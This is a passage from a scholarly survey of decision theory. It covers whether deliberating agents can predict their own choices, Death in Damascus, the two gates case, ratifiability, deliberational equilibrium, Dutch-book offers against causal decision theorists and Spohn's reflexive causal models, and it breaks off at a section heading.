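The acyclicity principle implies that agents should not estimate, while deliberating, how likely they are to choose each option. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already argued for this conclusion. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, from a strong one, that the agent should not assign probabilities to the options. Both theses apply only to the choice at hand, so agents may still forecast other people's choices and their own later ones.

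The argument starts from a standard way of measuring belief. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, you think rain is 70% likely. Suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and red is worth $5 more to you. Someone offers a bet that pays $2 if you order red. You can guarantee a win by ordering the wine you already wanted, so you would pay almost $2 for the bet. A similar bet on white is worth nothing, since winning $2 would mean giving up $5. By the standard measure, you are certain that you will order red.

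But if the prize is $100, you would pay almost $100 for the bet on red and almost $95 for the bet on white. These prices would imply probabilities of almost 100% and 95%, but the probabilities of two options that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100%. The prices depend on how much you stand to gain, because you control whether you win. Spohn concluded that the idea of a fair betting rate doesn't apply to your own present acts.

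Levi adds that if betting rates are probabilities, a rational agent will be certain of choosing one of the best options. The others are then no longer serious possibilities, so by the weak thesis they are no longer options, and a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi considers these probabilities useless to the agent, because someone choosing between wines needs to know how good each would be, not how likely they are to order it. He does not claim that agents who assign them contradict themselves.

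Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, replies that a bet can influence the probability it is supposed to measure. This shows that betting rates are sometimes a poor guide to belief, but not that there is no belief to measure. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. That drop would not show that he had no opinion about his sleep before the bet.

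Rabinowicz also objects that someone might be willing to buy the bet and order red, yet be wary of buying the bet alone, because they might change their mind about the wine. Levi answers that anyone with this worry doesn't fully control what they order, and so is not choosing in the relevant sense. His answer may be right about an ideal agent, but it makes the thesis less relevant to people, who often have such doubts while they deliberate.

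Hájek finds similar gaps in Levi's further step. Rational agents need not be certain of their own rationality. Even if they are, they may need time to work out which option is best, and until then several remain possible. Someone who is certain to order red can also still order white. Levi's thesis has odd consequences as well. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. He may have assigned both probabilities the day before, and would have to give them up when he started deliberating, even though he had learned nothing new.

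### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, Joyce (2002) goes further and argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions. To see an act as under my control, I must believe that deciding to do it will cause me to do it. As I deliberate, I become more confident that I will decide on whichever option looks better, and I have made up my mind when I am certain. Forming beliefs this way would be wishful thinking about most subjects, but beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so adopting one supplies the evidence for it.

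Joyce nevertheless agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also holds that free agents, while deciding, may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that the dispute is largely about words. Levi would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about a decision. On both accounts, people normally find out what they are going to do by deciding, not by studying their past behaviour.

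Liu and Price compare this to asking yourself whether you believe it is raining, which you answer by looking out of the window rather than into your own mind. In the same way, you answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. They admit that one could build a system that deliberated about a choice and predicted it at the same time. For example, a digital assistant could estimate its owner's next choice from past purchases and restaurant bookings while the owner was still choosing. Whether the owner and the assistant together make up one agent is again partly a matter of definition.

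This may reconcile Joyce with Levi about ordering wine, but it does not settle what to do when a predictor is involved. If the traveller in the two gates case begins to favour the East gate, that is a sign that the guard is there, whether we call the traveller's state of mind a belief or a partly formed intention.

### Rebelling against a forecast

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) considers someone who cares about forecasts for their own sake. Researchers have a machine that is 99% accurate at predicting people who haven't seen its forecasts. Bob, a rebel, won't do something if he hears he is at least 50% likely to do it, and will if he hears a lower figure. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

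This is the diagonal construction again, so at least one of three assumptions must be false: that some process accurately predicts every process, that some process always acts contrary to forecasts of itself, and that the second process can use the first. Askell favours giving up the first assumption. On this view, deliberation sometimes makes free agents unpredictable, even to someone with full information about them and even if they do nothing at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's thesis, because it allows that Bob can usually forecast his own acts, but it is also broader, because it covers forecasts by other people. Askell does not find the result very worrying, since the forecasts fail only where they influence what they predict.

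Bob could also predict his own choice and then try to do the opposite. Askell notes that Bob might never succeed. If he can't help making an accurate forecast between forming an intention and acting on it, he has no chance to defy the forecast.

Askell uses the example of Bob to question Joyce's claim that agents should never treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it. Joyce points out that the probability of an act drops out when agents calculate its expected value. But if Bob enjoys defying forecasts, then a forecast affects how much he will enjoy each option, and it seems reasonable for him to consider it. Liu and Price reply that if Bob defies a forecast he made earlier, his reason is the fact that he made it, not his present opinion about what he will do.

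Gaifman could say something similar, since he lets Eve react to the fact that Cassandra made a prediction about her. Eve might find that odd and think less of Cassandra, as long as she doesn't treat the prediction as a forecast. Bob only needs to know what the machine announced and then do something else. His reason doesn't refer to his own choosing, so the acyclicity principle doesn't rule it out. The principle removes Eve's loop, but it can't make a public forecast about Bob come true.

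### Certain, but still up to the agent

Levi's weak thesis implies that someone who is sure what they will do has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that this confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it by deciding. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do will change that chance, the outcome is uncertain but there is no point in trying to decide it. Conversely, you can be certain that you will marry your partner because you are certain that you will decide to, and the wedding still depends on your decision.

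Hieronymi uses a forecast from someone else to answer the objection that you are certain of your choice only because you have already made it. In the example, your best friend, who knows you well, is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend, so you are confident too. But the decision is momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way your friend expects you to eventually. As you gradually come to see them, you don't have to forget the forecast, and if anything you will trust it more.

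In a stranger example, you pay neuroscientists to make sure that at 7:30 every morning you decide to go for a walk. One cold morning, you decide at 7:20 to stay on the couch, though you are still sure that the scientists will change your mind. At 7:30 you think, "Eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." You were certain beforehand what you would decide, yet you still had to make the decision. You made it for reasons in favour of walking, whereas the forecast was based on evidence about the scientists' abilities.

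These examples count against Levi's weak thesis more than against Gaifman's principle. Your friend's forecast coexists with your deliberation about the child, but it isn't one of your reasons for adopting. Hieronymi thinks forecasts can be reasons. For example, you might agree to testify in court partly because you are sure you will tell the truth. But this is a forecast of a later decision, which both Levi and Gaifman allow agents to use.

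An agent can still misuse forecasts of later decisions. White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on using them but defends a limit. Hieronymi illustrates it with White's character Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now to impress a popular crowd. He uses his weakness to excuse taking a benefit that a more loyal person would have to give up. It would be different if he told the secret now because he expected to do more damage by letting it out later.

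In all of Hieronymi's favourable examples, agents confidently forecast that they will do what they have reason to do. In her unfavourable ones, the forecast goes against the agent's reasons. Professor Procrastinate, for example, has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He can look for a way to make himself write it, or turn down the invitation, but his reasons for writing stay the same whatever he predicts. The traveller's reasons change with the forecast, because expecting to leave by East is itself a reason to leave by West. The traveller will therefore find it hard to maintain a confident forecast, even if Hieronymi is right that certainty and choice are compatible.

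### What depends on the thesis

If agents should not assign probabilities to their present options, they can still use a modified evidential decision theory. The theory's formula uses the probability of each state given an act, which agents can take as basic instead of calculating it from the probability of the act. Levi accepts theories of this kind but rejects Richard Jeffrey's version, which also assigns probabilities to acts. In the two gates case, the evidential values are still 10 for East and 8 for West.

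Levi also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's accuracy to be the probability of each choice given the forecast. To find the probability of each forecast given the choice, the agent would have to know how likely each forecast was, and that would fix the probability of each choice too. But we can avoid this by defining the accuracy from the start as the probability of a correct forecast given each choice.

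Causal decision theory has more to lose. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever is in the opaque box, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely it is to be full. The two gates case is different, because the traveller needs the probability q that the guard is at East. If p is the probability that the traveller intends to leave by East and does so, and otherwise intends and uses West, then

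q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Without a value for p, the traveller knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9. East is better if q is below 5/9 and West is better if it is above, so causal decision theory gives no answer. More generally, Hájek points out that causal decision theory needs probabilities for acts whenever the acts are correlated with the facts their effects depend on.

Gaifman's principle forbids agents to treat their choice as evidence about anything on which it has no bearing. In Newcomb's problem this seems to favour taking both boxes, since the predictor has already acted. Yet Gaifman would take one box. He imagines repeated trials in which people who take one box keep finding the money, and concludes that an agent in such a world should regard the choice as bearing on the box's contents, even though they were fixed in the past. The principle therefore doesn't settle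 the problem, because the agent must first decide what a choice can bear on, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

The thesis matters less to the toxin puzzle. At midnight, drinking the toxin is a choice for tomorrow, so even Levi would let the agent predict that they will refuse. A resolute agent might object that they are also deciding tonight whether to drink, and so should not forecast that choice. Levi would not accept this, because he thinks his thesis rules out treating a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice among complete plans.

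If the thesis is false, the traveller can use a value for p, but it will soon change. Suppose the traveller starts undecided, with p at 0.5. Then q is also 0.5, East is worth 50 and West 40, and the traveller begins to favour East. Once p reaches 0.9, q is 0.82, so East is worth only 18 and West about 66. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, holds that a causal decision theorist should act only after taking account of all the available evidence about what the acts would cause. Here that includes evidence about which way the traveller is leaning, so on this view the traveller should not act on the first calculation.

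## What evidential and causal theory say when choosing an option counts against it

Leaning towards the East gate is a sign that the guard is there, which gives the traveller a reason to lean towards the West gate instead. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew attention to this kind of instability in 1978, in the essay that also introduced causal decision theory. Their example, Death in Damascus, adapts a tale that *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces to the ninth century or earlier. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks on his door in Aleppo and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

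Gibbard and Harper add some details to make this a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city where he will be. He knows all this, so being in Aleppo would give him strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus. He cannot change the entry now.

If the predictions are equally reliable for both cities, a follower of EDT is indifferent, because both choices are equally bad news. A follower of CDT can't settle on a city. If he thinks the book probably lists Damascus, he should ride to Aleppo. But once he expects to ride to Aleppo, he thinks the book probably lists Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus.

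*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) breaks the symmetry between the two cities by adding a $1 cost for the journey. Surviving is worth $1,000, and Death's predictions are never wrong. A follower of EDT expects to die in either city, so he stays and saves the dollar. A follower of CDT who is 90% sure that he will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so he begins to plan the journey.

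### Solving the two gates case

The two gates case has the same form if the guard has already taken up a post and the traveller is still deciding. Suppose the guard's reading matches the traveller's final intention 90% of the time, and the traveller leaves by the gate they finally intend to use. East then has an evidential value of 10 and West 8, so an evidential decision theorist goes East. They expect to meet the guard whichever gate they choose, but a mistake by the guard is worth more to them at East. They would make the same choice at any accuracy below 100%, as long as it was the same for both gates.

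A causal decision theorist needs the probability q that the guard is at East. As with the guard who only listens, the gates tie at 44.4 when q is 5/9. Since q = 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the traveller's credence that they will intend East, the gates tie when p is about 0.57. The traveller should choose East if p is lower than this and West if it is higher. Becoming confident that they will intend either gate therefore gives the traveller a reason to choose the other.

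The 57% is a different quantity from the 4/9 chance of going East that made the traveller unpredictable to a guard who ignored everything they said. That guard was trying to minimise the traveller's gain, while this one follows the reading.

### Ratifiability

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey, who had developed a leading version of EDT, proposed a test for cases in which a choice gives evidence about its own value. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes they have finally decided on it. The test relies on the fact that an agent can decide to do one thing and then do another, so we can ask what each act would be worth given the decision.

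Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box. The opaque box is then 99% likely to be full, so taking it alone is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If the agent has decided to take both boxes, taking one is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. A follower of EDT who considers only ratifiable options therefore takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does.

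In the two gates case, the test gives these values:

| | Leave by East | Leave by West |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided on East | 10 | 72 |
| Having decided on West | 90 | 8 |

Whichever gate the traveller decides on, the other then looks much better, so neither choice is ratifiable. The test rules out both gates, so the traveller can't use it to choose between them.

The result also depends on what the predictor tracks. The calculation for Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision and would miss a last-minute change. If the predictor foresees such changes too, an agent who decides on one box but then takes both should expect to find the opaque box empty. Taking both is then worth only $11,000 to a follower of EDT, and one-boxing becomes ratifiable. The gap between decision and act is real in the two gates case, because the guard reads intentions, but it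 isn't real in every case. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), describe Jeffrey's proposal as one of several attempts to let a follower of EDT reconsider partway through a decision, and judge these attempts largely unsuccessful.

If no option is ratifiable, some may still come closer than others. A simple graded version of the test compares how far each option falls short of the best alternative once the traveller has decided on it. East falls short by 62 and West by 82, so the traveller should go East, as EDT also recommends. But the shortfall measures how much more the traveller could have had, so someone who minimises it may still choose an option that loses money when another costs nothing. The offer described below can be adjusted to exploit this.

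### Deliberating until the options tie

Brian Skyrms suggested that a causal decision theorist can treat indecision as a process that ends. As the traveller deliberates, they become more confident of choosing whichever gate looks better, update their view of where the guard is, and compare the gates again. The traveller only has to "seek the good", which means raising the probability of an option only when it looks better than the average of all the options, weighted by how likely the traveller is to choose each.

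| Credence in choosing East | Chance that the guard is at East | Value of East | Value of West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 46 | 43.2 |
| about 0.57 | about 0.56 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 18 | 65.6 |

A traveller who starts at 0.50 and adjusts gradually approaches 0.57 and stops there. One who overreacts may jump to 0.90, then back below 0.57, and so on. Armendt notes that deliberators who adjust gradually always reach the tie in problems like Death in Damascus, and that those who move in jumps also reach it if the jumps shrink in a suitable way. In the version with the $1 journey, the man stops adjusting when he is 50.05% sure that he will stay.

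Philosophers disagree about how an agent at the tie should act. According to Armendt, Frank Arntzenius holds that ideally rational agents are always at the tie and that, acting from that state, they perform a "mixed" act, such as 57% East and 43% West. Joyce thinks agents reach the tie by using all the free evidence that deliberation provides, and that only their evaluations at that point should guide them. They may then pick either option. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that for many such problems the mixed-act proposal rests on an incorrect calculation of expected value, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

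How well the traveller can expect to do at the tie depends on what the guard can foresee. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes a predictor who foresees only that the agent will be undecided from one who also foresees which option the agent will then pick. If the guard can foresee only the indecision, a last-minute pick gives the traveller no evidence about where the guard is, and 44.4 is a fair estimate of the traveller's average payoff. But if the guard foresees the pick with the usual 90% accuracy, travellers who pick East get 10 on average and those who pick West get 8. A traveller at the tie can then expect only about 9, although they value each gate at 44.4.

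Elsewhere Schwarz gives an example in which an agent should avoid the tie. Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if his deliberation leaves him unsure which city he will choose. He has a 40% chance of surviving if he commits to either city, and none if he ends up unsure. It seems he should commit to one, even though neither city is ratifiable.

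Other philosophers have applied the deliberational approach more widely. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) takes Huttegger's account of how deliberation can bring EDT and CDT into agreement and extends it to unstable problems. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) uses Skyrms's model to answer Adam Elga's argument that a causal decision theorist can't both bet sensibly on the laws of nature and take both boxes in a suitable version of Newcomb's problem.

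### Accepting the instability

Armendt thinks that causal decision theorists don't need to reach the tie. At each moment, they should prefer whatever has the best expected effects according to their current beliefs. If they run out of time, or have better things to do, they should act on the beliefs they then have. Death's sister is no problem on this view, because further deliberation wouldn't be worth it. Armendt recommends a short cut for most people. If they recognise a problem of this kind, they can predict that thinking longer would lead to a tie, so they should "just pick".

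The drawback is that the answer depends on when the traveller happens to stop deliberating. A traveller who stops at 0.50 should go East and one who stops at 0.90 should go West, even though both have been told the same things about the guard and want the same things. Armendt accepts this because the traveller at 0.90 has further evidence from their own deliberation. He also accepts that agents in these problems will regret any definite choice they make.

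This is harder to accept when one option is safe, as in Andy Egan's Murder Lesion (2007). Joyce discussed a version with figures, which Soares and Levinstein retell. You have a gun aimed at a despot. Shooting and hitting is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion. Of those, 80% shoot, and all who shoot miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and all who shoot hit. Shooting doesn't cause the lesion, but two-thirds of the people who shoot have it.

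For a follower of EDT, shooting is worth

2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 = −16.7

so they don't shoot. A follower of CDT who starts with a 20% chance of having the lesion values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and prefers to shoot. Egan objects that it is irrational to choose the option that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

Armendt replies that CDT does not require you to act on your first calculation. Once you expect to shoot, you should think that you probably have the lesion, and then CDT favours not shooting. But if you expect not to shoot, you should think that you probably don't have the lesion, and CDT favours shooting again. The options tie when you are 25% confident that you have the lesion, which corresponds to being about 32% confident that you will shoot. Armendt suspects that people who share Egan's intuition have stopped after one step of this deliberation.

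That may explain the intuition, but it leaves the causal decision theorist free to shoot at the tie, even though people who shoot can expect to lose 16.7 and people who don't lose nothing. In a similar example of Egan's, someone must decide whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. *Egan and Agents* reports that in informal polls, philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed that pressing the button would be irrational.

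*Intentions and instability* offers another defence, arguing that Egan's objection fails if the agent's options are intentions. In the two gates case, an intention the traveller chooses before the guard looks affects where the guard goes. A traveller who was sure to follow through would therefore value intending East at 10 and intending West at 8 on causal grounds too, and would stably prefer East. The instability affects a traveller who is still choosing after the guard has moved.

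### A coin the guard cannot foresee

If choosing either gate is a sign that the guard is there, the traveller might do better to let a coin decide. Suppose that the guard can't foresee how a fair coin will land, and stands at East with probability r when the traveller means to toss one. The toss is worth

0.5 × 100(1 − r) + 0.5 × 80r = 50 − 10r

which is between 40 and 50 wherever the guard stands. For a follower of EDT, walking to the East gate without a coin is worth only 10, so they would pay up to 30 for the coin, and perhaps a little more.

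For a follower of CDT, tossing the coin has no effect on where the guard is standing, so its value is

C(coin) = ½ C(East) + ½ C(West)

The value of tossing a coin, fair or biased, is an average of the values of the two gates, so it can't be higher than both. If q is below 5/9, the traveller does better by going straight to East, and if it is above 5/9, by going straight to West. If q is exactly 5/9, the coin and both gates are each worth 44.4. A causal decision theorist may therefore be willing to toss a free coin at the tie, but will never pay for one.

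Arif Ahmed turned this into an argument against CDT, and Soares and Levinstein present it with figures. The man in Damascus can now travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1 for a coin whose outcome Death can't predict, though Death is otherwise never wrong. Survival is worth $1,000 to him. He is certain to die without the coin and has a 50% chance of surviving with it, so a follower of EDT values buying it at $499 and does so. A follower of CDT always values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, so he refuses. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models a similar problem in which Death may toss a coin too, and finds that EDT still favours the toss.

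The causal decision theorist reasons that one of the two cities is safe, and the man could go there for free. A friend who could see the appointment book would tell him which city that was, and would never advise him to spend a dollar on a coin. But he has no such friend, and he knows any city he picks will be the wrong one. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin if they actually faced this choice.

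If Death could foresee only that the man would be undecided, the man could pick a city at the last moment and survive half the time without paying for the coin. The coin is worth buying only if Death can also foresee such last-moment picks.

William Harper's defence of CDT uses ratifiability. In the original Death in Damascus, staying and fleeing are both unratifiable, but a 50–50 mixture is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on it thinks both cities are equally likely to be safe. In the two gates case, whether tossing a coin is ratifiable depends on how the guard responds to a traveller who means to toss one. If the guard is then equally likely to be at either gate, tossing the coin is worth 45 and going straight to East is worth 50, so the toss is not ratifiable. It is ratifiable only if the guard stands at East exactly 5/9 of the time.

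A predictor can also punish randomising. Paul Weirich considered a version in which Death would notice the man tossing a coin, set aside the appointment book and find him wherever he was. Armendt replies that this version artificially restricts the man's options, but also warns against claiming to have solved a problem by adding options to it.

In Soares and Levinstein's Death on Olympus, which involves no chance, Death perfectly predicts whether a man will stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus. In either city, the man gets 1,000 if Death is elsewhere and 0 if Death is there. On Olympus, he gets −1 if Death is elsewhere, but 500 if Death is there, because he can talk to the gods after he dies. A follower of EDT expects to meet Death wherever he goes, so he values climbing at 500 and either city at 0, and he climbs. A follower of CDT never climbs, because wherever Death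 is, he would do better in either city than on Olympus. Deliberating until the two cities tie doesn't change this. The case combines the instability of Death in Damascus with the dispute over Newcomb's problem, and someone who accepts taking both boxes may also accept not climbing.

### An offer that takes money from causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that they made the best of a bad situation, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that anyone can decline at no cost, but that causal decision theorists accept at an expected loss.

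A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer has no way to randomise that the seller can't foresee. Whichever box the buyer takes, it has a 25% chance of containing the money, so buying it is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

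A follower of EDT therefore buys nothing.

A follower of CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₀ be the buyer's probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted the first box and the second box. The first box contains money if she predicted anything else, which has probability p₀ + p₂. For the second box, the probability is p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. At least one box therefore seems to be worth

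0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and the buyer takes it. As soon as they have paid, they agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that turns this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT expects on Monday that they will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay the $0.20. They could have kept all their money by refusing both offers. A set of deals that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

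One reply in defense of causal theory is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. Neal also asks whether such problems could ever arise. But the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal decision theorist will still expect to gain at least $0.125 by buying one of them, but will lose $0.10 on average. Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, anyone who knew its code could predict it perfectly.

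A buyer with an unpredictable coin could toss it to choose a box and make a profit. But CDT permits this only when the boxes seem equally good and never requires it. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Causal decision theorists will then avoid tossing the coin, because that would cause the loss, and will buy a box in the usual way.

Someone might defend the Monday payment by comparing it to Newcomb's problem, where an agent who follows CDT would pay before the prediction to be bound to one-box, but would refuse to one-box afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in Newcomb's problem the predictor looks at the agent between these two decisions, and the agent changes course because it can no longer influence the contents of the box. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

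Schwarz, discussing a different sequence of choices, gives causal decision theorists a possible answer, which is that agents control only what they do now and should treat their own later acts like those of another person. If the buyer can't stop themselves from buying a box on Tuesday, it makes sense to pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid losing $0.25. This is a good defence of Monday's choice, but it doesn't defend Tuesday's purchase, which loses money even without the Monday offer.

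Causal decision theorists could also change the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version in which the buyer follows the policy they would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the Monday fee, but it makes no difference in the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice. Restricting the buyer to ratifiable options doesn't help, because buying the first box, buying the second and buying nothing are all unratifiable.

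The graded test does better at first. Suppose that the seller's mistakes are evenly divided between the other two options. A buyer who has decided on one box values it at −$0.25 and the other box at about $1.63, so the chosen box falls short by $1.88. For a buyer who has decided to buy nothing, the shortfall is only $1.63, so under the test the buyer should buy nothing. But the seller can respond by putting $4 instead of $3 in each box when she predicts no purchase. This raises the shortfall from buying nothing to about $2.38, while the shortfall from buying a box stays at $1.88. The buyer then buys a box and loses about $0.12 on average.

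Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest using several probability distributions instead of one. The buyer judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. On some distributions the first box is probably empty, and on others the second is, so the buyer takes neither. The buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better on every distribution. In the two gates case, suppose the traveller knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9. East is worth at least 10 and West at least 8, so the traveller prefers East. Over the same range, a fair coin is worth at least 41, and the traveller would pay for it. The drawback is that an agent who follows this rule is extremely cautious and will turn down many good bets when no predictor is working against them. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* similarly combines risk aversion with deliberation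 to defend causal decision theorists.

### When good news is not a good reason

EDT handles the two gates, the coin and the seller's offer without difficulty, because it counts any connection between an act and the state of the world, even if the act doesn't influence that state. In other cases, this leads people to give something up for good news, which David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

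Gallow gives a simple example in *Decision and Foreknowledge*. You may take a box on the left or a box on the right. A predictor who you are certain is accurate has put $100 in each box if you were going to take the left one, and $10 in each if you were going to take the right one. A follower of EDT values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10, and would pay up to $90 to take the left one instead of the right. Yet the two boxes contain the same amount. A friend who could see inside them would think that anyone who paid was wasting money.

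Gallow agrees that taking the left box is intuitively appealing, but thinks people confuse control over what they believe with control over what is in the boxes. An evidential decision theorist can reply that people who take the left box leave with $100, while those who take the right box leave with $10. This repeats the Newcomb dispute in a case where the better-paid option costs nothing.

Medical examples are less favourable to EDT. In one by Huw Price, which *Egan and Agents* discusses, an early stage of migraine makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a headache. The chocolate is harmless, but a follower of EDT may still avoid it because eating it would be a sign that a migraine is on the way. Evidential decision theorists often answer with the "tickle defence", which holds that people can usually notice a craving, and that once they have, eating the chocolate gives them no further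 evidence of a migraine.

This defence doesn't help with a case of blackmail that Soares and Levinstein take from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she would not. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

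She can be almost sure that there are no termites if she pays, and that there are if she refuses. A follower of EDT therefore pays $1,000 to avoid the news of a $1,000,000 loss, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Suppose one house in ten has termites and the predictor is never wrong. Homeowners who would pay receive the letter whenever their houses are sound, so they lose $900 on average. Homeowners who would refuse pay nothing, and their houses are no more likely to have termites. The blackmailer can therefore profit from followers of EDT, just as the seller can profit from followers of CDT.

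*Egan and Agents* tries to repair EDT by having agents check whether it would mislead them. They look for something that matters to them and is correlated with their act but not affected by it, such as the approaching migraine. If treating the act as evidence about that thing would mislead them, they assign it the same probability whichever act they consider. If the traveller did this with the guard's position, the evidential calculation would become the causal one, and the traveller would again need to know how likely the guard was to be at East.

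## Causal theories that include the agent's own decision process

Causal decision theorists take both boxes because nothing they do in front of the boxes can change what is inside. But if whatever makes an agent take one box also led the predictor to expect it, a causal analysis should start with that earlier cause rather than with the act. Some philosophers think that a causal decision theorist who reasons this way should take one box.

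Causal graphs make the difference easier to see. A causal graph has a point for each relevant fact and an arrow from each fact to whatever it directly influences. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the money the agent receives, but no arrow runs between them. The alternative graph starts with the agent's decision, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. The act and the prediction still determine the money, and every arrow runs forwards in time.

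### Spohn's reflexive models

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) uses the alternative graph to defend one-boxing on causal grounds. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it self-pitying to complain that the game rewards irrationality.

By a decision, Spohn means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. An "ordinary" model includes only acts and outside events, while a "reflexive" model also includes the decision as a cause. The argument has four steps:

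1. In the ordinary model, the act does not influence the prediction, so taking both boxes is better, as standard CDT concludes.
2. Add the decision to the model. If the agent decides before the predictor looks, the decision causes both the act and the prediction.
3. With an accurate predictor, deciding on one box then has the higher expected value. The figures match EDT's, but here they measure the effects of the decision.
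4. Remove the decision again, leaving a model of the act alone. The act and the prediction are still correlated, because they had a common cause, so the smaller model needs an arrow between them. Spohn draws it from the act to the prediction, and taking one box is better in this model too.

Spohn rules out backward causation, although the new arrow seems to run backwards in time. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause that the smaller model leaves out. An arrow from the prediction to the act could not replace it, because the agent is free to set the act, and a model for making choices therefore deletes every arrow leading into the act.

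The toxin puzzle works the same way. If the agent decides only when facing the vial, the decision comes too late to affect the scan, so the agent should refuse to drink. If the agent decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. In Spohn's version the prize is $10,000, which is worth more than a few hours of sickness, so the agent should decide to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the next day the agent drinks without further thought.

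Kavka would ask how anyone could reach this state, knowing that drinking will be pointless. In Spohn's model, each act results from exactly one decision, and an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided. Kavka could agree with that, but it doesn't show that people who foresee the reasons they will have tomorrow can stop themselves from acting on those reasons.

Spohn still rejects EDT, because he thinks a correlation matters only when the agent's own decision produces it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. Now suppose the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Spohn concludes that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. But someone who already has the desire has already run the risk, and giving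 up cigarettes would not help them. Bratman objects to drinking the toxin for a similar reason.

### Deciding before hearing the question

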